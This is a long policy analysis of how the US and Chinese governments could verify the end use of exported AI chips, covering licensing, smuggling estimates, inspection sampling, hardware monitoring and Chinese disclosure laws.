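# What the US and Chinese governments would have to disclose to each other to verify the end use of advanced chips

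## How the end use of exported chips is verified, and why China's consent matters

End-use verification means checking whether an exported product is with the approved buyer, in the approved place, and used for the approved purpose. Governments have done this for decades with machine tools, aircraft parts and chemicals. The United States now tries to do it with AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, which is hardest in China. US rules mainly aim to keep the best of these chips out of China, but since January 2026 the US government has also licensed some powerful ones for sale there. Once such a chip arrives, everything the US government would want to check about it is on Chinese territory.

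Most AI chips are graphics processing units, which can carry out many calculations at once, and data centres buy them by the thousand. The best-known are designed by the American company Nvidia, whose chips include the H200. Its American rival AMD designs the MI308 and the MI325X. A search company can use an H200 to rank web pages, and a weapons laboratory can use the same chip, with different software and data, to train a model that detects ships in radar images.

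The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*, a US Commerce Department guide for exporters, warns that advanced AI can speed up battlefield decisions, planning and logistics, and can help with electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence, jamming and facial-recognition surveillance. It also describes China's "military-civil fusion" strategy as deliberately blurring the line between civilian companies and the armed forces, which means a buyer's name doesn't reliably indicate how the buyer will use the chips.

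### Licences and lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses and polices American exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An export licence permits a particular sale, and BIS can attach conditions to it. BIS checks compliance with those conditions by sending officials to the foreign buyer for an end-use check. This can be a pre-licence check, done before BIS decides on the application, or a post-shipment verification, done after delivery, when the official can ask to see the goods.

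BIS also keeps lists of foreign parties. The Entity List names organisations that the US government has specific grounds to think are acting, or may act, against American security or foreign policy. Exporters generally need a licence to sell them any item under US jurisdiction, and BIS usually refuses it. The Unverified List names parties whose good faith BIS could not confirm, sometimes because a check never took place.

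### Where the chip is, who has it and what it computes

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a July report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, divides the job into three parts:

- End-location verification establishes whether a chip is still in a place or country where it is allowed to be.
- End-user verification establishes whether the organisation that acquires the chip, or gains access to its computing power, is legitimate.
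- End-use verification, in the narrow sense, establishes whether the computing serves a prohibited purpose.

A chip can pass the tests of location and user but fail the test of use. Suppose BIS licenses a thousand H200s for an internet company in Hangzhou. An inspector visits the company's data centre, counts a thousand chips and matches the serial numbers. The company's own engineers operate them, so the location and user are both right. But at night the same engineers use the chips to train a signal-recognition model for a military radar institute. The inspector can't detect this because the racks look the same.

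Verifying where chips are and who owns them does not always show who uses them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought Nvidia servers, put them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. An inspector who found those servers in Malaysia would have confirmed their location and owner, but not that the people using them were in China. Grunewald (2026) notes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that this kind of remote rental is generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. US officials also suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips were smuggled into China, which Megaspeed denies.

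### Which chips China may buy

BIS restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) describes what followed. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS extended the restrictions to those chips in 2023, so Nvidia introduced the weaker H20. In April 2025 BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 and at first refused to grant one. It reversed that decision in August on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

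The larger change came on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The following month, BIS dropped its presumption of denial for the H200 and comparable chips, including AMD's MI325X. It now reviews license applications case by case, with conditions on testing, volume and end use. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. The rules may not clearly cover the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia released in September 2026.

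The US has approved the sale of far more AI chips to China than have been delivered. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000. Reuters reported in *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) that the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

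In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Part of the reason is that China must also approve the imports. James reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, with most of each company's allowance restricted to locations outside the mainland (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 600,000 more in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China altogether in November (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

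### How many chips have gone astray

Diversion is the movement of a chip to a user, place or purpose that its export terms forbid. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it "indisputable" that diverted chips are reaching China, but says the exact volume is unknown. A widely cited figure is more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) attributes it only to "one estimate". The closest match to that figure is a median estimate of 466,000 chips in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power.

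Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. For the export side, its researchers compiled a dozen cases from indictments, court records and press investigations, which add up to about 157,000 chips. In the biggest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The researchers lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of grey-market sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. They ran both calculations with thousands of random draws and combined the results, giving more weight to the export side.

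Because a newer chip does far more work than an older one, such studies also count in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
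| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.09 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later ones draw on the first. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist produced the first by extrapolating from known cases, and the Center for a New American Security published it (CNAS 2025). Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk used it as the starting point for 2025, and Epoch drew on it for the Chinese half of its own model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a wide range for China's total computing power and argues that Washington needs some view into cloud companies' operations to narrow it.

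Most of the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips comes from one guess, the share of smuggling that has been detected, which Epoch puts between 10% and 80%. About 314,000 chips would have been smuggled if the known cases were half of the total, and nearly 1.6 million if they were a tenth. No evidence now available shows which figure is closer. Epoch based its central value of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is reasonable in the absence of better data.

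The known cases are uncertain too. The 157,000 chips include 50,000, almost a third, that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025. Nvidia has since said that it found "substantially" all of them by visiting more warehouses, and Epoch's model did allow for the possibility that none had gone to China. But Grunewald relays a newer account in which a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which put about 240,000 banned chips into China. The Congressional Research Service gives the same sum for Blackwell chips that Megaspeed supplied to data centres in Southeast Asia. The two accounts differ on whether the chips were smuggled or only rented out.

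Customs records provide evidence of chip smuggling that does not come from informants or prosecutors. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap does not prove smuggling, but servers that left Malaysia undeclared and were declared on arrival in China would produce it.

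Even the low end of Epoch's range is about five times the number of H200s that Grunewald thinks have reached the mainland under licence, so checks on licensed buyers in China currently cover a small part of the restricted American hardware there.

### What a licence can reach

American export law still applies to goods after they leave the United States. BIS's regulations cover the first sale, any resale to another country and any transfer within the buyer's own country. BIS can therefore forbid a company in Shenzhen to transfer its H200s to a neighbouring company, and can punish an American exporter that knowingly went along with the transfer.

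US officials need China's consent to inspect the company's building. Under the general rule that the Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the 1927 *Lotus* case, a state has wide freedom to make laws about conduct abroad, but it may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule or agreement permits it. BIS officers at the US embassy in Beijing visit Chinese companies through China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), under an understanding that the two sides reached in 2004. MOFCOM is often involved before the sale as well. For controlled goods worth more than $50,000, the American applicant must generally ask the Chinese importer to obtain an end-user statement from the ministry.

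If China does not consent to a check, Washington can restrict further exports. The International Trade Administration says that if someone prevents a check, BIS may examine the company's later applications more closely or put it on the Unverified List or the Entity List. The company bears the penalty even when the ministry caused the delay. The penalty also works only while the company wants more American chips and Beijing is willing to let it buy them, and Beijing's import approvals show that it is often unwilling. The Congressional Research Service says BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China, and regards this as a challenge to a basic premise of American licensing.

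Checks would still require China's consent if someone other than BIS carried them out. Avellar points out that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and suggests that exporters or accredited private auditors could do many of the checks. A private auditor would still need a visa and access to the site. Remote methods need less cooperation, but a chip can respond to a signal from abroad only if its operator leaves it connected.

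### One-way and two-way verification

All of the American checks described so far are one-way. The seller's government makes inspection a condition of the sale, and information goes only to the seller's side and only about the goods sold. China has designed a similar system. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced export rules for rare earths and other materials that would have made foreign firms disclose sensitive details about how they used these materials. Beijing suspended the rules for a year as part of a deal on American export controls.

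Two-way verification would require an agreement by both countries to open facilities to each other. The US and Chinese governments have no such agreement for AI chips. Verification would cover whatever the agreement limits, which could include chips that neither side sold to the other, such as those Huawei makes in China or those in American companies' own data centres. Avellar argues that tools developed for export enforcement could later help monitor international AI agreements, and that export controls are a good place to try them out. The tools may well carry over, but the terms would have to change, because China has little reason to trust readings from American-run equipment and the United States has little reason to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres on conditions set by Beijing alone.

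A one-way check starts from a licence, which gives the inspector a buyer, an address and a quantity to compare with the chips on site. Smuggled chips have no such record. An agreement that counted every large cluster would include them, but China would first have to declare them. Selling these chips is not a crime in China, so a declaration need not expose anyone to prosecution there, but it would give Washington a list of companies to sanction.

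## How much each side must disclose for a check to mean anything

Most checks, like a declaration of smuggled chips, create a risk for the side that discloses, because the other government can use what it learns for other purposes. Political scientists call this the transparency–security trade-off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this trade-off is the main reason rival states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when a limit would save both money.

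### When a deal is possible

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. The first state can agree not to arm in return for concessions, which it loses if its rival catches it cheating. The first state can either let inspectors in or stay closed, in which case the rival must rely only on spies and satellites.

A secret arms programme costs the first state an amount k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G, but the new weapons are plain to see, so the concessions stop. If the programme has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ, and the concessions stop then too. Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, the state has no reason to cheat when

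(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here S is the largest reward the rival can offer, and the transparency requirement is the lowest chance of detection at which cheating is no longer worthwhile. Suppose the programme costs 2 and has a 20% chance of success, success is worth 50, and S is 20. The requirement is then a 25% chance of detection. If success is worth 70, it rises to 50%.

Disclosure also has a maximum, the security requirement. The more the inspectors see, the better their own state would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would gain more by exploiting what it knows than by keeping the deal. The inspected state foresees this and refuses to disclose that much. Suppose the rival needs a 50% chance of detection, but the inspected state can safely allow only inspections that give 40%. Then no deal is possible, however much both sides want one. In an online appendix, Coe and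 Vaynman get the same main results when both states can arm.

The same two limits on disclosure apply to licensed chip sales, although these are not arms control. The minimum depends on how much damage cheating could do. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a cap of zero. Likewise, if Washington's worry is China's total computing power, it can check a company with 75,000 licensed chips more loosely than it would have to check a complete ban.

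An inspection thorough enough to verify compliance can also expose unrelated secrets, and a government may obstruct it to protect them. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping Saddam's opponents, so inspections could threaten his safety. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. They could make the same mistake about a Chinese company that closes a hall to protect a secret unrelated to American chips.

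The treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that better-designed inspections can make a deal possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. Later it proposed intrusive inspection of a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987, although American officials knew the Soviets could still hide some violations.

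### What an inspector could learn

How severe the trade-off is for AI depends on three things, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford University. They are how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond what it needs to, and how much the other side already knows from spying. A chip inspection could expose:

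- **Model weights**, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model. Reading serial numbers doesn't reveal them, but connecting equipment to a server might.
- **Training methods**, including code, choice of data and the way engineers link the chips together. An expert could learn something about the last of these just by looking at the cabling.
- **Customers' data**, if the site belongs to a cloud company.
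- **Military or intelligence work**, which an inspector might infer from job records, guarded rooms or the people on site.
- **The site's location and layout**, including its power supply, cooling and network connections, which would help someone planning an air strike, sabotage or a cyberattack.
- **The stock of chips**, including smuggled and Chinese-made ones.

Model weights and methods matter most to the side that is ahead, because disclosing them would help its rival catch up. Concern about commercial secrets alone can stop an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets.

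The side that is behind has more to fear from an accurate count. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks were dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought the shortage was tolerable only while other countries didn't know about it. Similarly, China might not want the United States to know how many working chips China has, or how many of them are smuggled, since the United States could then aim its export controls at the worst shortage. Locations are also more sensitive for a country with few large sites, because losing one would eliminate a larger share of its computing power.

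If only the United States inspects, it discloses almost nothing, so it has little reason to ask for less access. It has more reason when inspections go both ways, because it must also disclose information. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US", and it recommended limiting the inspections.

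AI chips are also a hard case because they have both civilian and military uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies and found that arms control almost always failed when military and civilian uses looked alike and the technology was widely used across both the armed forces and the economy. They call this combination the "dead zone". An article in War on the Rocks places large AI clusters between the easy and hard cases. A cluster's size and power use make it easier to monitor, but it may serve commercial customers, spies and the military at once. An agreement to count chips is therefore much easier to negotiate than one to check what they compute.

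### How many chips an inspector has to check

Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 200 of them, or 2%, are missing. An inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each pick has a 98% chance of landing on a chip that is there, so the chance that n picks find at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

Fifty checks give a 64% chance and 150 give 95%. The formula assumes the same chip can be picked twice, so it slightly overstates the number of checks needed. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) used similar reasoning to calculate how many chips an inspector must sample to catch a forbidden training run. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adapted it to counting chips.

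The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing, and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 1,000 of the roughly 40,000 H200s in mainland China were missing, about 120 random checks across all of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. ChinaTalk's *how to enforce the chip ban* estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would give BIS more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling chips on the scale of a supercomputer. Small diversions take many more checks to find. If 20 chips were missing from the site of 10,000, the inspector would need about 1,500 checks for the same 95% chance. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) notes that, in audits generally, checking a tenth of the items will almost certainly find a bad one if there are fifty, but has only a 10% chance if there is just one.

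These numbers hold only if an inspector can recognise a gap. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. If inspectors spot only half of these fakes, they need about 300 checks instead of 150. Avellar recommends testing that the equipment works and checking the labels for signs of tampering.

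### What a closed hall does to the result

Now suppose the operator may close half the halls to inspectors and puts all 200 gaps there. The inspector then has no chance of finding a gap, even by checking all 5,000 chips in the open halls.

The area closed to inspectors doesn't have to be large to hide a diversion. A room declared to hold 200 chips could be empty. Whatever the sample size, an inspector can't rule out a diversion that fits inside the closed area, so gaining access to more of the site helps more than checking more chips. Negotiators can also bargain over how much stays closed. If they let an operator close a room for 100 chips, they accept that 100 chips may be gone, which might be acceptable if it keeps a military customer's work secret.

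The chance of detection also depends on who chooses the closed halls. Say the site has ten equal halls, the 200 gaps are all in one of them, and the inspector randomly picks five to open on arrival. The hall with the gaps has a 50% chance of being opened, and if it is, 150 checks will almost certainly reveal them. Four visits, each with a new draw, give about a 94% chance of finding the gaps. The operator still keeps half the site closed on any one day, but has to be ready to protect its secrets in every hall.

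Whole buildings can also escape inspection because nobody has declared them. Baker notes that the early system of nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Looking for undeclared sites takes far more work than sampling declared ones. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studies how to find hidden clusters of as few as 16 chips in the United States from their electricity use. If a cluster is hidden behind the meter of a larger business, inspectors would have to visit the possible hosts, which in many scenarios would take around 30,000 inspections a year. China would have to share detailed electricity data before anyone could try the same method there.

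### False alarms

Chips also go missing for innocent reasons. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year. If an honest operator recorded none of those replacements, it would have 45 unexplained gaps, and 150 checks would have a 49% chance of finding at least one.

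An inspector can avoid most false alarms by waiting for several gaps before raising the alarm, but then has to check more chips to catch real cheating:

| Chips checked | Gaps needed to raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm (45 innocent gaps) | Chance of catching 200 missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 49% | 95% |
| 150 | 3 | 3% | 58% |
| 520 | 6 | 3% | 95% |

A full replacement log would solve most of this problem and reveal little. Without one, false alarms can undermine the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, more frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. A Chinese company that expects to be put on the Unverified List over a few badly recorded repairs has less reason to let inspectors in.

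### Notice and moving time

Two hundred chips fill 25 standard eight-chip servers, which would fit in a truck or two. If the missing servers are an hour's drive away and the operator gets a day's notice, it can bring them back, and the chance of detection falls from 95% to zero. Notice therefore has to be shorter than the time needed to return the chips. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem. Baker reports that states that accept the stronger form of safeguards must admit inspectors to declared facilities at two hours' notice for some inspections, down from 24.

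Avellar proposes that BIS name a chip at random and require its owner to ship it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip smuggled into another country would probably arrive late. The check works less well for chips licensed for use in China, because a company could retrieve one from an unapproved user in another Chinese city within two days.

Short notice makes it harder for the operator to protect its secrets, because it needs time to stop a job, clear the servers' memory and cover equipment. Inspectors could instead watch the exits from the moment the operator receives notice and enter the halls later. Baker suggests that inspectors examine whatever leaves a room or the building during a visit, with cameras as a backup. He also suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum time, so that an operator can't explain every missing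 chip by saying it left the day before.

### Whether technology can widen the range

Many researchers think that technology can ease the trade-off by revealing only whether a site complies, as the missile sensor did. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a hypothetical military data centre, disconnected from outside networks and fitted with devices that monitor its chips. Only brief, checkable statements of compliance would leave the building. Harack and colleagues think that a few years of serious effort could make it possible to verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, and they describe a way to monitor chips while hiding their exact location.

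This reply assumes, first, that both governments trust the device. Beijing would have to believe that it contains no hidden transmitter, and Washington would have to believe that Chinese engineers can't falsify its reports. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that cheaters could get around most such devices until research progresses substantially, and note that many of the technologies don't exist yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid part of the problem by monitoring a cluster's traffic without any processor that both sides have to trust.

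It also assumes that the devices are on all the chips that matter. Each device reports only on the chips it is attached to, so someone still has to look for others. Inspectors would probably also have to visit to confirm that nobody has removed or altered the devices. China would then be asked for much of the access the technology was meant to make unnecessary. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to verify AI agreements, concedes that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may get in the way before technical ones do.

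A cheaper way to keep secrets from inspectors is to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends. This is easiest to do before construction starts, and it helps only if the armed forces don't then rent computing time in the civilian data centres.

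## What Washington and Beijing want disclosed, and what each withholds

Neither the United States nor China has published a proposal for verifying AI chips jointly. Their positions are scattered through regulations, ministry statements and summaries of summits. The two governments disagree even about whether the United States is entitled to ask for disclosure.

### Whether the controls are legitimate

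Washington holds that it may set conditions on American technology wherever it goes. In mid-November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to AI chips, the kind of rental that Megaspeed offered. BIS said the rule would stop Chinese users from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted to China.

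China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", its usual term for American law applied outside the United States. In a response published in full in National Business Daily's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It asked Washington to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if it refused.

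MOFCOM's complaint concerns only Chinese companies' dealings with third countries. The ministry did not deny that a seller may ask what a buyer does with controlled goods. It could hardly do so, since Article 17 of China's own Export Control Law requires officials to assess and check the end users and end uses of Chinese exports.

The terms of the H200 sales raise a different objection. The United States takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through American territory for testing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that accepting these terms could, in Beijing's eyes, mean "recognizing Washington's authority over supply-chain rules". The Fudan researchers do not speak for the government, but their argument is consistent with Beijing's reluctance to approve imports. The argument also suggests that Beijing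 might let an American officer into a data centre but refuse to sign anything that describes the visit as required by American law.

### Who may inspect

Washington wants its own officers to see the goods, and many in Congress also want the chips' location tracked. A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would require such tracking on advanced chips and make exporters tell the government if a chip has been diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). By September, Senate leaders had agreed to put Cotton's version into the annual defence bill, which was stalled until after the November elections.

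Beijing lets American officers visit only through MOFCOM, and it distrusts checks built into the hardware. In 2025 its internet regulator questioned Nvidia over possible tracking functions in the H20, and the Fudan researchers report that the American testing requirement has heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. In public, though, Chinese officials have mostly attacked the tracking bill as part of a larger package. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the Chinese embassy's response in July to Cotton's bill and two others. The embassy spokesman told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, but made no specific objection to tracking.

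The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, led a group of trade associations that asked Congress to drop the tracking bill. They argued that even the impression of growing government control over American technology does harm, because foreign buyers will distrust the technology.

Neither government has publicly proposed a neutral inspector for chips. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, but the foreign ministry spokesman who repeated that position in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) was talking about rules for AI in general. Private auditors sent to count H200s would need protection from Chinese law and would want Beijing's written permission first. In 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees.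 The city's statistics bureau later fined the company about $1.5 million for investigating without approval.

### Chinese chips and reciprocity

A licence check covers only goods under American jurisdiction, but Washington thinks those goods include some chips that Chinese companies design. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American software or equipment to make them. MOFCOM replied that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measure could be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

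This gives a Chinese company a reason to limit inspections even if all its American chips are in order. An officer who comes to count H200s may walk past a row of Ascend servers, and BIS could treat those servers as evidence of a violation. The company might cover them or close the hall, but doing so could also hide a shortage of H200s. It would help if BIS promised to use what officers see only to check the licensed chips, but it has not publicly offered to do so. Neither government has proposed a joint count that includes Chinese-made chips.

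Both governments say they want reciprocity. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the two presidents agreed in May to build a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the wording had become "respect, fairness and reciprocity". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, explained how Beijing interprets these terms in Xinhua's *开辟大国相处正确之道 书写中美关系历史新篇* (2026). Respect includes respect for sovereignty, fairness means that neither country seeks absolute one-sided advantage, and reciprocity means that the two are sovereign equals who address each other's concerns on equal terms.

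A system in which only American officers inspect is hard to reconcile with Wang's definition, though he wasn't talking about inspections. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the views of Cai Cuihong, a Fudan scholar who applies the principle more directly to AI. She favours mutual exchanges on safety incidents and model-testing methods. She also says China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. This is an expert's view, not a government demand, and Beijing has not publicly asked to inspect American data centres.

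### What follows from a failed check

Washington's natural response to a failed check is to put the company on the Unverified List or the Entity List. Beijing sees such listings as suppressing Chinese companies, and it can retaliate. A revision to China's Foreign Trade Law that took effect in March 2026 widened the trade measures it can take against foreign parties that it believes have harmed its sovereignty, security or development.

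The penalty also depends on politics in Washington. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then delayed an Entity List designation for months. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list on November 23, 2026, after the affair became public.

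Beijing has also seen Washington bargain over penalties. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to any business at least half owned by listed parties. Without such a rule, a company that fails a check may be able to buy through a subsidiary. Washington suspended the rule for a year as part of the trade truce of November 2025. *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that changing the timetable of a published BIS rule through trade talks departed from past practice.

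This weakens a company's incentive to cooperate. If the company expects Beijing to negotiate its penalty away, it has less to fear from failing a check. Even if it passes, Washington may still add it to the list for reasons unrelated to the inspection.

### Chinese laws that limit disclosure

Even a Chinese company that wants to cooperate may not be free to hand over what BIS asks for. The main provisions are these:

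| Law | Provision | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021) | Article 36 | Nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. |
| Export Control Law (2020) | Article 32 | Nobody in China may send export-control information abroad if it could endanger national security or interests. |
| State Secrets Law (revised 2024) | Articles 13 and 64 | State secrets can include economic, scientific and technological matters. Government bodies must also protect less sensitive "work secrets". |
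| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | Article 4 | Espionage includes illegally giving foreign parties documents or data that bear on national security or interests. |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Article 12 | Nobody may carry out, or help carry out, a foreign country's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. Those harmed may sue. |
| MOFCOM's blocking rules (2021) | Articles 5 and 7 | Chinese parties must report foreign measures that improperly restrict their trade with third countries. MOFCOM may forbid compliance. |

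Suppose BIS asks the internet company in Hangzhou for the serial numbers of its H200s, its repair log and a list of the jobs it ran last month. Article 3 of the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, so the law covers all of these, even on paper. Because BIS enforces American law, the company should get approval from the Chinese authorities before it answers. If it answers without approval and the consequences are serious, the authorities can fine it up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and suspend its business.

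Article 36 allows disclosure with approval. Chinese authorities handle foreign requests under treaties and agreements, or on the principle of equality and reciprocity. MOFCOM could therefore agree to a standard list of information for every check, such as serial numbers and repair records, and arrange approval in advance. But the article doesn't name the approving authority, and a company might want more than a ministry official's presence at the check as proof of permission.

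The job list is harder to disclose because it could reveal a military customer or a state research project. The company can't safely decide what counts as secret, since the secrecy authorities make that decision in unclear cases. Employees also face a personal risk under the Counter-Espionage Law, which doesn't define "national security and interests". An engineer who answers an American officer's question about a cluster may be unable to know in advance whether the answer is legal, so the safest course is to refer every question to the ministry.

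A company may decline to answer because it has sold its chips, because Beijing has forbidden it to speak, or because its lawyers are cautious, and BIS cannot easily tell which.

If the licence bars Entity List companies from using the H200s, the Hangzhou company must turn them away. One of them could then sue it under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law for helping to carry out a discriminatory foreign measure. The 2021 blocking rules fit this case less well because they concern trade with third countries. They are a closer match for the November 2026 rule on renting chips in places such as Malaysia.

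Beijing strengthened these tools in 2025. In March the State Council issued regulations for the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law that allow countermeasures to include a ban on giving data to sanctioned foreign parties. In October MOFCOM put TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see who made them, on its unreliable entity list and barred people and organisations in China from giving it data. Beijing could do the same to a private auditor whose findings it disliked.

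### What the United States would withhold

American law protects much of the information that Beijing would want before agreeing to a check. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to keep licence applications and related enforcement information from the public, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority. Congress can bypass the Export Control Reform Act's restriction, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee did in 2026 when it released the approval figures for Tencent, Alibaba and others.

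MOFCOM already sees part of this information when a Chinese importer asks it for an end-user statement. It doesn't see how BIS assessed the buyer or what other agencies told BIS about the buyer.

The intelligence behind a suspicion is more sensitive. US law requires the Director of National Intelligence to protect sources and methods. BIS can put a company on the Entity List without publishing the evidence, and its public notices usually give only a short reason. A company may ask BIS to remove it from the list, but may have to argue against evidence it has never seen.

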